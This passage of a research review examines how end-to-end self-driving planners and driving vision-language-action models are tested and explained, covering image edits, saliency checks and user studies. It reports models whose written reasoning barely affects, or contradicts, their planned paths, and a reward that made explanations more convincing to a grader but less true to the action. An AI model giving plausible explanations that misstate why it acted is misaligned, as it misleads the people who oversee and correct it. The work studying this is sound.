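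The error hardly changed in most scenes, but in a few it shifted by more than a metre. In many scenes the prediction improved, so an average that let gains and losses cancel would have hidden part of the effect. Some of the change may be a reaction to the oddly empty street left after deleting nearly nine in ten road users. The models were less sensitive when the researchers deleted a smaller number of irrelevant road users.

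### Editing what the cameras see

An engineer can easily test a planner that works from an object list by deleting an entry. Testing an end-to-end planner this way requires a new image in which the object is gone and the road behind it looks real.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six published planners to find any that were right for the wrong reason, such as one that never gets near a pedestrian because it always plans short paths. They painted a pedestrian out of real images, deleted the matching lidar points for planners that used lidar, and compared the paths each planner produced with and without the pedestrian.

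The main test used 246 scenes from Singapore. Because the car was stationary in most of them, the researchers also ran each planner with its speed input set to 4 or 8 m/s. That produced 4,428 combinations of scene, speed and planner. In 787 of these, the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be, so detecting the pedestrian should have changed the plan.

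The researchers counted a response as avoidance if the path moved by at least half a metre on average and gained at least half a metre of clearance. Only 15 of the 787 cases (1.9%) met both conditions. The typical planner left its path almost unchanged, with a median gain in clearance of at most 3 centimetres.

The plans covered only 2.5 seconds and the car never followed them, so the test misses any braking that would have come later. It is also rather artificial to give a planner a moving speed while its cameras show a stationary view. At the recorded speeds the rate was about the same, one in 53, but the sample was very small.

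As a control, Yang and colleagues darkened the images to imitate night. On average, the darkening moved every planner's path more than removing the pedestrian did. Yang and colleagues treat lighting as irrelevant to the correct plan, which is debatable because a careful driver may well slow down in the dark. The 15 cases out of 787 are stronger evidence that these planners made little use of the pedestrian.

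The edits need testing too. An independent detector found the pedestrian in all the original images and still detected a pedestrian in 8.5% of the edited ones. The researchers also pasted painted patches onto empty road, where they should have had no effect. These patches moved the plans by 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did, so a small part of the measured effect came from the editing.

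Erasing an object from an image can leave traces of it behind. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle whose red tail-light glare stayed in the image after the vehicle was removed. A planner that kept braking might be responding to the glare. Five people gave three removal tools scores out of 5. The highest-rated tool, which also removes shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61, while the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40.

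Manalu and colleagues also measured how far each planner's path moved when they blanked its cameras, and used that distance as a scale. A 20-centimetre shift after removing a pedestrian is large for a planner whose path moves 30 centimetres without images, but small for one whose path moves five metres.

Newer tools can make such edits in bulk. Gagvani and colleagues had a vision-language model propose at most one change per scene from a list of ten, such as turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian, and then made the change with an image editor. *SparseWAM* (2026) describes 1,600 pairs of original and edited images, with 400 each for removing the vehicle ahead, inserting a pedestrian, changing the scene to night and adding rain. It warns that an edit can leave part of the target visible or alter other vehicles or the road without anyone noticing, so the test may change more than one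 thing.

Simulators that generate whole driving scenes allow finer changes. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) describes swapping an object's identity while keeping the layout and motion the same, so the original path is still correct. Planning was substantially worse after edits to identity, layout or motion than in unedited generated scenes. This is the right baseline because artificial images alone may make a planner drive worse.

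### Searching for the smallest change that flips the decision

A program can also start from the opposite decision and search for a change that produces it. *OCTET*, a method by Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), rebuilds a street photograph from 40 adjustable blobs, each with a position and an appearance. It then looks for settings z that minimise

L_decision(M(G(z)), y) + λ L_dist(z, z₀)

Here G turns the settings into an image, M is the driving model and y is the decision the user wants to see. The first term is small when the model makes that decision. The second measures how far the settings have moved from their original values, z₀, and λ sets its weight. The program therefore tends to make a few small changes.

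In one scene, the model did not choose "stop" although the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on. *OCTET* found that the model would have chosen "stop" if that car had been closer with brighter lights. Adding a different vehicle with its brake lights on had the same effect. A heat map could have highlighted the car ahead, but not shown whether the car's distance or lights mattered.

Zemni and colleagues tested whether such images help people find a fault. They trained a model to judge whether the car could turn right, with a deliberate flaw that let cars on the left influence the answer. Forty people saw examples of its decisions, and half of them also saw the generated images. Those who saw the images correctly predicted 70% of the model's answers on new scenes, compared with 52.5% for the others. When asked to describe how the model worked, 65% of the group that saw the images mentioned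 the left side, while nobody in the other group did.

That difference is impressive, but the study compared the images only with having no explanation, and the model judged single photographs rather than driving. An image that flips the decision also shows only one way to flip it. If the car ahead is closer and its lights are brighter, either change alone might have been enough. *OCTET* helps to separate such changes by letting the user restrict the search to one object or to appearance alone.

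### What heat maps show

A heat map colours the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a network's output. It is much quicker to make than a set of edited images, and it looks convincing when the bright area falls on a cyclist.

Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, made heat maps for PilotNet, Nvidia's steering network. They averaged the activity in each layer to get one map per layer. Starting from the top, they enlarged each map to fit the one below and multiplied the two, carrying the result down to the camera image. An area stayed bright only if it was active in every layer. The maps highlighted lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on one road, the grass at the side.

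Unusually, Bojarski and colleagues tested the maps by changing the image. Shifting only the highlighted areas sideways changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted areas, taken together, controlled the steering. It does not show that each highlighted object mattered. The researchers had also widened the areas by 30 pixels, so some of the surroundings moved too.

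They thought it sensible that the heat map highlighted grass, because human drivers also use the edge of the road. Pomerleau's network also steered by grass, which worked until it reached a bridge, where there was none. Even when a heat map accurately shows which cue a network uses, someone still has to judge whether that cue will be present on other roads.

Many heat maps are never tested this way. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two simple checks using image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and separately trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot in both cases.

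Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed because their maps barely changed after the network had lost everything it had learned. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. A method like this could outline a cyclist clearly whether or not the network used the cyclist in its decision.

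Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both checks. Other methods produced maps that still looked right after the network's weights were randomised, even though the pattern of positive and negative influences had changed completely. Adebayo and colleagues therefore warn against judging a map by its appearance. Passing the checks shows only that a map depends on the network, and the map may still be wrong about which object mattered.

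*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that two models can receive the same attribution score for an input and respond in opposite ways when that input changes. The proof applies to a large class of methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a baseline.

Suppose two planners brake at 2 m/s² for a cyclist 20 metres away and do not brake on an empty road. If the cyclist is the only input and the empty road is the baseline, the cyclist gets a score of 2 in both planners. Moving the cyclist to 15 metres away makes one planner brake harder and the other release the brakes, a difference the scores can't show.

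Attention maps, another kind of heat map, show how much weight a network gives to each part of the image at one stage, but later stages may make little use of that information. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) therefore say that attention picks out areas that "potentially influence" steering, and they add a second step to find the ones that do. Li and colleagues' version of this step hides each candidate and reruns the model. Their method identified 62.7% of the causes of congestion stops, compared with 8.9% for choosing the object with the most attention. The two methods used different kinds of attention, so the extra step may not explain the whole gap.

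Attention maps can also be too vague to suggest a cause. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) reports that adding ordinary visual attention to the planner ChauffeurNet produced diffuse maps that did not make the model easier to interpret.

Motional's planner received no camera images, so an engineer could have made a camera heat map only for the perception module. That map would probably have highlighted the cyclist, because the module had detected the cyclist. The map could have been accurate even if the planner chose a path through the cyclist.

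## Explanations in words and whether they report the cause

Some driving systems now produce explanations in words, such as "slowing for the pedestrian on the crossing". Unlike a heat map, such a sentence seems to need no interpretation. These systems are built on vision-language models, which take in images and text and output text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

### Words after the decision and words before it

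In one design, the explanation is generated after the decision, often by a separate model. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested this by showing recorded driving clips to Video-LLaVA, a general model that answers questions about videos, and asking why the car was acting as it did. Video-LLaVA had no access to whatever had controlled the car, so its answers were guesses based on the video.

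In the other design, the model writes its reasoning before it plans a path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which outputs a driving path as well as text. It takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short piece of reasoning, and then plans a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. A separate network, the action expert, produces the path by starting from random numbers and refining them in a few steps into accelerations and steering. Writing 40 tokens of reasoning takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each plan.

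The model chooses a path τ from the distribution

p(τ | x, c)

where x stands for the images, motion history and prompt, and c for the words. Writing the words first allows them to influence the path but does not force them to. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, the action expert reads the model's internal record of the images, motion and prompt along with the reasoning. If x alone predicts the human's path well enough, the action expert can learn to ignore c. The words and the path will still usually agree, because both depend on the same scene.

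CW-Net is stricter in this respect, because its final step receives only the concept scores.

### A true statement about the scene can be false about the car

Atakishiyev and colleagues sort the possibilities into four combinations.

| Action | Explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | In three real driving clips, Video-LLaVA's answers fitted the scene. |
| Correct | Incorrect | The car turned right. Asked why it was turning left, Video-LLaVA answered that it was avoiding oncoming traffic. |
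| Incorrect | Correct | A car runs a red light, and the explainer replies that it should have stopped (a hypothetical case). |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | The car drove through a red light, and Video-LLaVA answered that the light had turned green. |

They used only six clips and some deliberately misleading questions, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

"Correct" here means that the explanation fits the scene. On Motional's test track, "I stopped for the cyclist" would have gone in the first row, because there was a cyclist and the car did stop. A model given the camera feed would probably have produced that explanation. The explanation would still have been wrong about why the planner stopped the car, because the planner's input included no cyclists.

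An explanation can also be wrong about the road but correctly report why the car acted. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers from the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign. A Tesla read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could have prompted a passenger to intervene. The message would help because it would reveal the car's misreading of the sign. An explainer that read the sign correctly could not have properly explained the acceleration.

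The hypothetical answer in the third row is also incomplete. It identifies the car's mistake, but an engineer would still need to know whether the car misread the light or detected it correctly and ignored it.

### Plans that do not need the reasoning

A simple way to test whether a model uses its reasoning is to remove the reasoning. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a vision-language model on about 50,000 driving samples. GPT-4.1 wrote the example reasoning with hindsight, using a description of each scene and the path the human driver went on to take.

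The scores below cover three seconds of driving.

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first, with all inputs | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Reasoning and images, but no motion or route information | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| Reasoning first, with a contradictory decision swapped in | 92.39 | 92.17 |

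The last row reports the most direct test. Song and colleagues let the first model write its reasoning, replaced the decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and then let the model plan. The model's score hardly changed.

They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion, so a drift to the left became one to the right. In every sample they inspected, the text still supported the original direction while the planned path went the other way.

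These results show that the models depended mainly on the car's motion and route, much like the planners that did well on nuScenes without cameras. But over three seconds, recent motion predicts so much of the path that a model hardly needs to reason. Its written reasoning might matter more in harder scenes.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar result for two driving models. Removing the reasoning while keeping the images and motion history left their paths almost unchanged. The paper calls the reasoning "functionally decorative with respect to action".

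### Teaching a model to ask "what if"

Some researchers hope it will help to train models in counterfactual reasoning, where a model considers what would have happened if something had been different. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Hayeon Oh and Donghwan Lee, November 2026) tests what this training changes.

They used accident videos because an accident usually has an identifiable cause. They combined three existing collections into a set of 8,005 clips and kept 1,344 for testing. They trained two versions of each of five vision-language models. Both versions had to state whether there was an accident, whether their own car was involved, what happened and why, before choosing to stop, decelerate or keep going. One version also had to write a "what if" question and its answer before choosing. For example, the question might be what would have happened if a pedestrian had obeyed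 the signal, and the answer might be that there would have been no collision.

The table gives the percentage of clips in which each model chose the right action, first without counterfactual reasoning and then with it. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Should stop | Should decelerate | Should keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 20.4 → 26.2 | 29.2 → 24.9 | 78.0 → 67.2 |
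| InternVL2-2B | 17.3 → 26.5 | 22.8 → 26.2 | 83.2 → 78.8 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 20.1 → 27.8 | 25.4 → 27.4 | 74.3 → 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.7 → 45.7 | 38.2 → 36.7 | 59.3 → 45.1 |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 16.9 → 30.0 | 26.7 → 30.0 | 69.7 → 53.8 |

With counterfactual reasoning, all five models did better on clips where they should stop and worse on clips where they should keep going. In ordinary driving clips without an accident, the Qwen model wrongly chose to stop or decelerate 25% of the time without counterfactual reasoning and 69% of the time with it. The difference remained after further training with rewards, at 22% versus 67% under one method and 12% versus 61% under another.

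If the models had learned to recognise danger, they should have relied more on the part of the image that showed it. Oh and Lee mapped the image areas linked to certain words in the models' answers and measured how much these areas overlapped with the object that caused the accident. For the Qwen model's answers about what to do, the overlap was 17.4% without counterfactual reasoning and 17.5% with it. Such maps are only indirect evidence, so Oh and Lee also tested the models by hiding parts of the image.

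In frames from just before the collision, researchers hid either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. People changed their decisions mainly when they could no longer see the cause. The Qwen model with counterfactual reasoning changed its decision in 52% of clips with the cause hidden, 55% with an irrelevant object hidden and 52% with background hidden. Without counterfactual reasoning, all three figures were about 46%.

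Hiding a patch of background changed about half the decisions, which is odd. If the model often gives different answers to the same clip, that variation could obscure the effect of hiding the cause. Running the unedited clips twice would show how much of the change was random.

### What might have made the models cautious

Oh and Lee conclude that counterfactual reasoning acts as a linguistic shortcut, changing the model's choices without improving its causal understanding. To test whether alarming words make the model brake, they added either hazard-related or safety-neutral text to ordinary driving clips. The Qwen model with counterfactual reasoning wrongly stopped or slowed in 72% of clips with the hazard text and 79% with the neutral text, so alarming words alone can't explain these errors.

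The experiments give stronger evidence that the models did not learn to pick out causes than about what made them cautious. The models were also weak at the task. Half the test clips were "keep going" clips, and the rest were split evenly between the other two kinds, so a model that always kept going would have been right 50% of the time. With the table's figures weighted to match this mix, no model got more than 53% right. Counterfactual reasoning raised overall accuracy for two models and lowered it for three.

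The models had at most seven billion parameters and chose between three actions, none of which involved steering. A larger AI model wrote the training labels, and people who checked 100 of them judged 86 usable. Oh and Lee acknowledge that their findings may not apply to specialised driving models. Their questions are also about a past accident, whereas a driving model would normally need questions about its own next move.

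### How caution can raise a score

The Qwen model's results show how much a score can depend on the mix of scenes. With counterfactual reasoning, its overall accuracy on the test Oh and Lee used fell slightly from 44.6% to 43.2%. If the model should have stopped in half the clips and kept going in the other half, the same answers would have given a rise from 40.5% to 45.4%. A benchmark with many hazards would have shown an improvement, even though the model was no better at telling which object was dangerous.

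A score based on distance from the human's path can reward a different kind of caution. Oh and Lee compared path-planning models trained with and without counterfactual reasoning on OmniDrive, an existing driving dataset. In the 1,676 samples where the human moved at least half a metre sideways, the model trained without this reasoning planned such a move 18.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the model trained with it.

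Suppose 10 of 100 scenes require a two-metre swerve and the rest require driving straight. One planner swerves correctly in five of the ten but also swerves needlessly by two metres in ten of the others. It is two metres off in 15 scenes, so its average error is 0.3 metres. A planner that never swerves misses all ten necessary swerves but makes no other errors, so it gets a better average of 0.2 metres.

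Oh and Lee suggest that this could explain some of the gains other researchers have reported from counterfactual reasoning. They show that this is possible, but not that it explains any particular result.

### Training the words and the path to agree

Nvidia has tried to connect the words to the action more closely. For *Alpamayo-R1*, people and AI models labelled 700,000 video segments with a driving decision and its causes. They could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, which ruled out anything that had not yet happened. They also had to prefer the immediate cause, so if the car was waiting behind another at a red light, they would name the stopped car rather than the light. These rules are sensible, but the labellers still had to infer the human driver's reasons from a recording.

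Learning from these labels did not ensure that the model's words matched its planned path, so the team added rewards. For one, an AI grader compared the model's reasoning with the reference explanation and the camera image. For another, a program converted the planned path into simple actions, such as slowing gently or steering left, and compared them with the behaviour described in the text. This reward was 1 if both speed and steering matched and 0 otherwise.

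The team tested the rewards on a small version with half a billion parameters.

| Training | Reasoning grade (out of 5) | Consistency | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| With reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

Rewarding good reasoning alone made the explanations more convincing to the grader but less consistent with the car's planned path. The grader never saw the path, so describing it accurately did not increase the reward. Adding a reward for consistency fixed much of this mismatch and brought the path closer to the human driver's.

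That is an improvement, because text that describes braking while the car accelerates is worse than no text. But the reward measures only whether the text and the path agree. The model can get the reward by making the path follow the words, or by writing words that fit a path it would have chosen anyway. The reward also doesn't measure whether the stated reason is correct, so a plan to slow down for a cyclist would match the text "slowing for the red light".

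Reasoning appeared to help the car drive. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that in difficult scenes, the reasoning model's paths were about 12% closer to the human's than those of a model trained to output only paths. In 75 simulated scenarios, the share of drives that left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Part of this benefit could come from what the model learns while training on explanations, even if its path does not depend much on the words it writes while driving.

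*Counterfactual VLA* (2025) describes a model that reviews its own plan. The model drafts a plan, such as accelerating towards a junction, predicts what would happen, and can change the draft to slowing down and giving way before it produces the final path. Its path scores were 17.6% better than those of a model that output only paths, and 9% better than those of a model that drafted a plan without reviewing it. Its safety score rose by 14.7%. The 9% gain suggests that the review is useful. Showing that the words themselves change the path would require editing the written revision and checking whether the path changes to match.

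### Editing the model's own words

Manalu and colleagues ran this kind of test on four other driving models. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model plan again from the same images. Even a harmless change of wording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

where D is the average distance between two planned paths. A Δ near zero means that changing the meaning had no more effect than rephrasing it.

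They tested three of the models on 349 real driving events. The table gives Δ in metres for each edit. For comparison, the last row gives the plain distance the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.667 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Replace the text with meaningless filler | 0.440 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Rewrite the decision, such as left to right | 0.261 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
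| Reverse the decision using a fixed template | 0.037 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.112 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA more than changing the text's meaning did. Alpamayo-1.5 responded consistently to changes in meaning, but even the strongest edit moved its path less than a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

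The Alpamayo-R1 model in this test had learned only from labelled examples. Alpamayo-1.5 had the same design but was also trained with rewards, through reinforcement learning. The difference in their results is good evidence that further training can make the model's path depend more on its words.

Yet deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text had almost no effect. The images and motion history were apparently enough to produce nearly the same path, even though a false statement in the text could change it. Removing one of two sufficient causes has no effect while the other remains, as with the two pedestrians blocking the road.

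Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text matched the planned path. When the reasoning mentioned going left or right, they looked at which side the path ended on. The path matched the words in 66 of 74 cases for AutoVLA, 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1 and 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5. AutoVLA's path matched its words about nine times in ten, even though their meaning had little effect on the path. For the model whose path responded most to the meaning of its words, the two matched slightly less than half the time.

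AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could determine both its words and its path and so make them agree. The figures for the Alpamayo models may understate how often their words and path agree. Their text often describes a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left and then returns to its lane can end up slightly to the right, especially on a bend. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane at the moment of the nudge would be a fairer test.

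Finally, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that each model had named as important and ran the model again. The new reasoning never mentioned the erased object as if it were still there, so the text did respond to the images. The planned path did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to "nudge right" around a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, the text changed to nudging left for a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed almost the same.

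## What drivers and engineers do with an explanation

A faithful explanation makes a car safer only if someone reads it in time and acts differently because of it. On Motional's track, the explanation also had to change a belief that the safety driver had good reason to hold.

### How correct stops lead to a false belief

A driver who has watched a car stop for a cyclist ten times has some evidence that it will stop again. By one common rule of thumb, the chance of another success after n successes and no failures is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so after ten stops it is 11/12, or about 92%.

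The same ten stops are no evidence of why the car stopped. Suppose the driver starts out 90% sure that the planner brakes for cyclists and thinks there is a 10% chance that a backup brake does it instead. At the test speeds, the car would stop safely every time in either case, so the ten stops should not change the driver's probabilities.

The driver needs to know why the car braked to predict what it will do in new conditions. Someone who thinks the planner brakes for cyclists will expect a safe stop at 54 km/h as well as at 36 km/h. With the backup brake assumed in the earlier example, the car stops in time at 36 km/h but hits the cyclist at 54 km/h.

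Psychologists call a person's working idea of how a system operates a mental model. People seem to form false ones easily. When Kenny and colleagues showed 30 members of the public replays of the track cases, the participants' first written answers mostly resembled the safety driver's initial beliefs.

Good driving can also make people like a system without helping them understand it. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, showed 231 people a one-minute video of a simulated self-driving car on a highway. Some saw the car reach a finish line and others saw it crash, although the same software drove it both times. People who saw the successful drive viewed the system more favourably, but explanations didn't improve their predictions any more than those of people who saw the crash.

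An explanation can correct a false belief only if it looks different depending on which reason is true and reaches the driver early enough. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment in which drivers busy with a memory task got a takeover request seven seconds before reaching a collision ahead. At 100 km/h, that is about 194 metres. A backup brake that triggers one second before impact leaves no time to read a percentage and interpret it. The explanation therefore has to correct the belief on an earlier approach, as the low cyclist score did on the track.

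### Beliefs before and after an explanation

The replays were part of an online study of the three track cases. Nine Motional drivers and test staff took part, along with the 30 members of the public. Each participant watched the front-camera video, chose between two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, and predicted what the car would do if something changed. They rated their confidence in both answers and explained their prediction in writing. Then they watched the same video with CW-Net's readings added and answered again.

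Beliefs improved for eight of the nine staff and 27 of the 30 members of the public. Kenny and colleagues counted a belief as improved if the participant switched from the wrong reason to the right one, became more confident in the right reason, or became less confident in the wrong one. A participant could therefore count as improved while still being fairly sure of the wrong reason.

The written answers showed the same pattern. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, compared each person's two answers and tended to judge the later one closer to the true reason. The researchers tuned its instructions on the staff's answers and then ran it once on the public's, so the result for the public is more reliable. People whose choice of reason improved also tended to make better predictions, which is useful evidence because the display did not state those predictions.

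No participant watched a replay twice without the readings, so some of the change in answers could come from a second look, or from guessing that a repeated question calls for a new answer. Having only two reasons to choose from makes this more likely. A participant who blamed the traffic cone and then saw "approaching stopped vehicle" on the screen could switch answers without understanding the planner.

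Kenny and colleagues recognised this problem in their preprint, which reported an earlier study with 120 participants. They asked participants how much they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken belief. Average agreement was 3.37 among people who saw the explanations and 5.46 among those who did not. They did not ask about the corrected belief because the explanation essentially states it, so the question would have been "too leading". The later replay study asked people to choose a reason right after seeing the explanation, so it is open to the same objection.

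The preprint's results leave out a more troubling case, the phantom stop caused by the path generator. Participants who saw the explanation did significantly better on the study's measure in this case too. The explanation moved them away from the driver's belief even though it named the wrong cause, so a change in belief is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

One of the published cases has a milder version of this problem. The study treated parked vehicles as the true reason for the stops beside them, but the road test it relied on had changed several things at once.

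### Situational awareness on the streets of Las Vegas

The larger study used a standard method for measuring situational awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Kenny and colleagues recruited 100 people online and kept 99 after checking their attention and viewing times, so the one exclusion can hardly have affected the result. Of these, 51 saw CW-Net's readings and 48 saw the car's speed and steering instead.

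Each person watched 12 clips from Las Vegas, six with surprising behaviour, such as an unnecessary stop, and six without. After each clip the screen went black and six yes-or-no questions appeared. Four were about what the car was registering (perception), one was about why it was acting as it did (comprehension), and one was about what it would do if something changed (prediction).

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, d also determines the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the explanations outscores one who did not. With no effect, that chance is 50%.

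| Questions | Surprising clips: d | Chance of outscoring | Unsurprising clips: d | Chance of outscoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 | 82% | 0.085 | 52% |
| Comprehension | 0.996 | 76% | −0.514 | 36% |
| Prediction | 0.606 | 67% | −0.142 | 46% |

The effects in surprising clips are large, given that the explanation is only a few percentages on a screen. Prediction, which matters most to a driver, improved least, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 1.01.

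Kenny and colleagues report no significant effects in unsurprising clips and conclude that the explanations did no harm there. That conclusion is too strong given the comprehension result. With groups of this size, its d of −0.514 gives a p-value of about 0.012, which would normally count as significant. It is above the threshold only after a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here six, to give about 0.008.

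The correction is good practice, but a result that narrowly misses significance is not evidence of no effect. The explanations may well have made people worse at understanding ordinary driving. One possible reason is that many of CW-Net's concepts often activate when they don't apply, so viewers may have looked for causes that weren't there.

### Did the display give away the answers?

A safety driver drove the car in all the Las Vegas clips while the planner ran in the background. Kenny and colleagues chose moments when the driver's behaviour happened to resemble the planner's behaviour on the track, such as waiting beside parked vehicles. The literal answer to any question about why the car had stopped was that the safety driver had stopped it.

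The correct answers therefore cannot have come from what the planner made the car do. The paper's Methods give the scores above which a concept counted as active, but describe no independent check on the reason for each action. The answers marked correct seem to describe what the planner was registering, which the explanation group could see on the screen, while the control group saw only speed and steering.

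The placeholder sensibly gave both groups a similar amount to read, but it means the perception questions may have tested little more than whether people could read the display. The prediction question is harder to answer just by reading the display, because viewers have to work out what follows from the readings. A tougher comparison would have given the control group a map of the detected objects and the planned path. The track car's dashboard already had both, so this comparison would show what the concepts add.

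The researchers also chose only two surprising clips for each of three concepts, from about five hours of driving. Those hours contained no cyclists, so the researchers used pedestrians instead and never retested the cyclist case. Participants watched from home and could not brake or take over, and neither online study measured crashes or takeovers.

### Wrong explanations for correct driving

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos from a driving simulator in which the car always drove correctly and lawfully. Each video came in three versions that differed only in the car's explanation, which was both spoken and written on the dashboard. If the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation was that it was braking for a pedestrian. The other two were that it was braking for a cyclist and that it was merging right because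 of a cyclist.

People rated each version from 0 to 10, except for the choice between relying on the car and taking control.

| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Chose to rely on the car | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

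Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that viewers' confidence in the driving fell although the driving was identical. The viewers' reaction was reasonable, because a car that brakes for a pedestrian but reports a cyclist may have misidentified what is in front of it, and the next mistake might affect its driving. They treated the explanation as evidence about the car's reasons, as someone looking for hidden faults should.

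They could do so only because the mistake was visible. Anyone watching the road can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, but they can't see whether the planner is ignoring the cyclist. Kaufman and colleagues cite research by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believe the system anyway.

The size of the drop may not carry over to real rides. Every participant saw all three versions of the same scenes, which made the errors stand out, and the sample was young, with an average age of 23.6. The participants' general trust in self-driving cars did not change significantly over the session, but afterwards they felt they understood less about why such cars make their decisions.

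### Explanations people like and explanations they can use

Asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor way to choose one. Tambwekar and Gombolay gave each participant the rules that controlled their simulated car in one of four forms containing the same information: a decision tree, plain text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a short program.

Participants watched four eight-second clips and predicted the car's next moves, then did the same with the explanation in front of them. The main score rewarded confidence only when it was justified:

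score = Σ cₐδₐ − Σ c_bδ_b

Here δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, c is the person's confidence from 0.2 to 1, and a and b stand for after and before the explanation. Someone who was fully confident and wrong about a clip before the explanation, then fully confident and right after it, would gain two points.

People got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right with the decision tree than with the simplified text, but they rated the text as more useful. People with little computer-science experience gained relatively more from text, so the best format also depends on the reader.

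Kaufman and colleagues describe an experiment by Koo and colleagues in which people drove more safely when the car told them both what it was doing and why, but preferred to hear only why. Kaufman and colleagues also warn, based on their own work on an AI driving coach, that too much information can overwhelm people. CW-Net's second version has ten concepts whose percentages keep changing, and the participants in its online studies were not under the pressure of supervising a moving car.

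### The safety driver

At 15 m/s, a driver who looks at the dashboard for two seconds covers 30 metres without watching the road. The first seconds after a driver resumes control also carry elevated risk, according to *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), which used simulator data from 41 people.

A safety driver can use an explanation most safely between approaches to a cyclist. A low cyclist score is a good reason to start the next test more slowly and ask an engineer to investigate. Once the engineer has found the fault, an instruction to take over before reaching a cyclist is better than any percentage, because the driver doesn't have to interpret a score.

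The track tests only weakly support this use, because they included no comparison with drivers who lacked the display and did not measure whether the display made takeovers faster or safer.

The dashboard's map may also have given the driver a better clue. It showed the planner's chosen path as well as the detected objects, so in the cyclist tests the path presumably ran through the cyclist. Kenny and colleagues do not report that the driver noticed this. A warning that sounds when the planned path crosses a detected road user would be easier to act on than either the map or a score that stays low.

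### The engineer

An engineer can check an explanation against the logs, so it can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose explanations trigger alerts, and one alert in five points to a real fault. An engineer who spends half an hour on each alert finds a fault every two and a half hours on average, which is a good rate. But a driver who took over at every alert would do so needlessly four times out of five.

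Kenny told MIT News that engineers could use the readings to improve the system, and several of the track cases fit this use. Tomov writes that the explanation helped the researchers understand and eventually fix the stops beside the traffic cone. The team also got clues from the readings in the cyclist case and the path-generator failure.

In these accounts, the people who built the tool describe its successes, but not the time engineers spent on false leads or the faults the readings missed. The nine Motional staff in the replay study answered the same questions as the public and had no logs to check. A proper test would give two groups of engineers the same faults and logs, give only one group the concept readings, and compare how long each took to reach the right diagnosis. Until someone runs that test, the case for giving engineers these explanations rests mainly on how easily they can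 check them.

### The passenger

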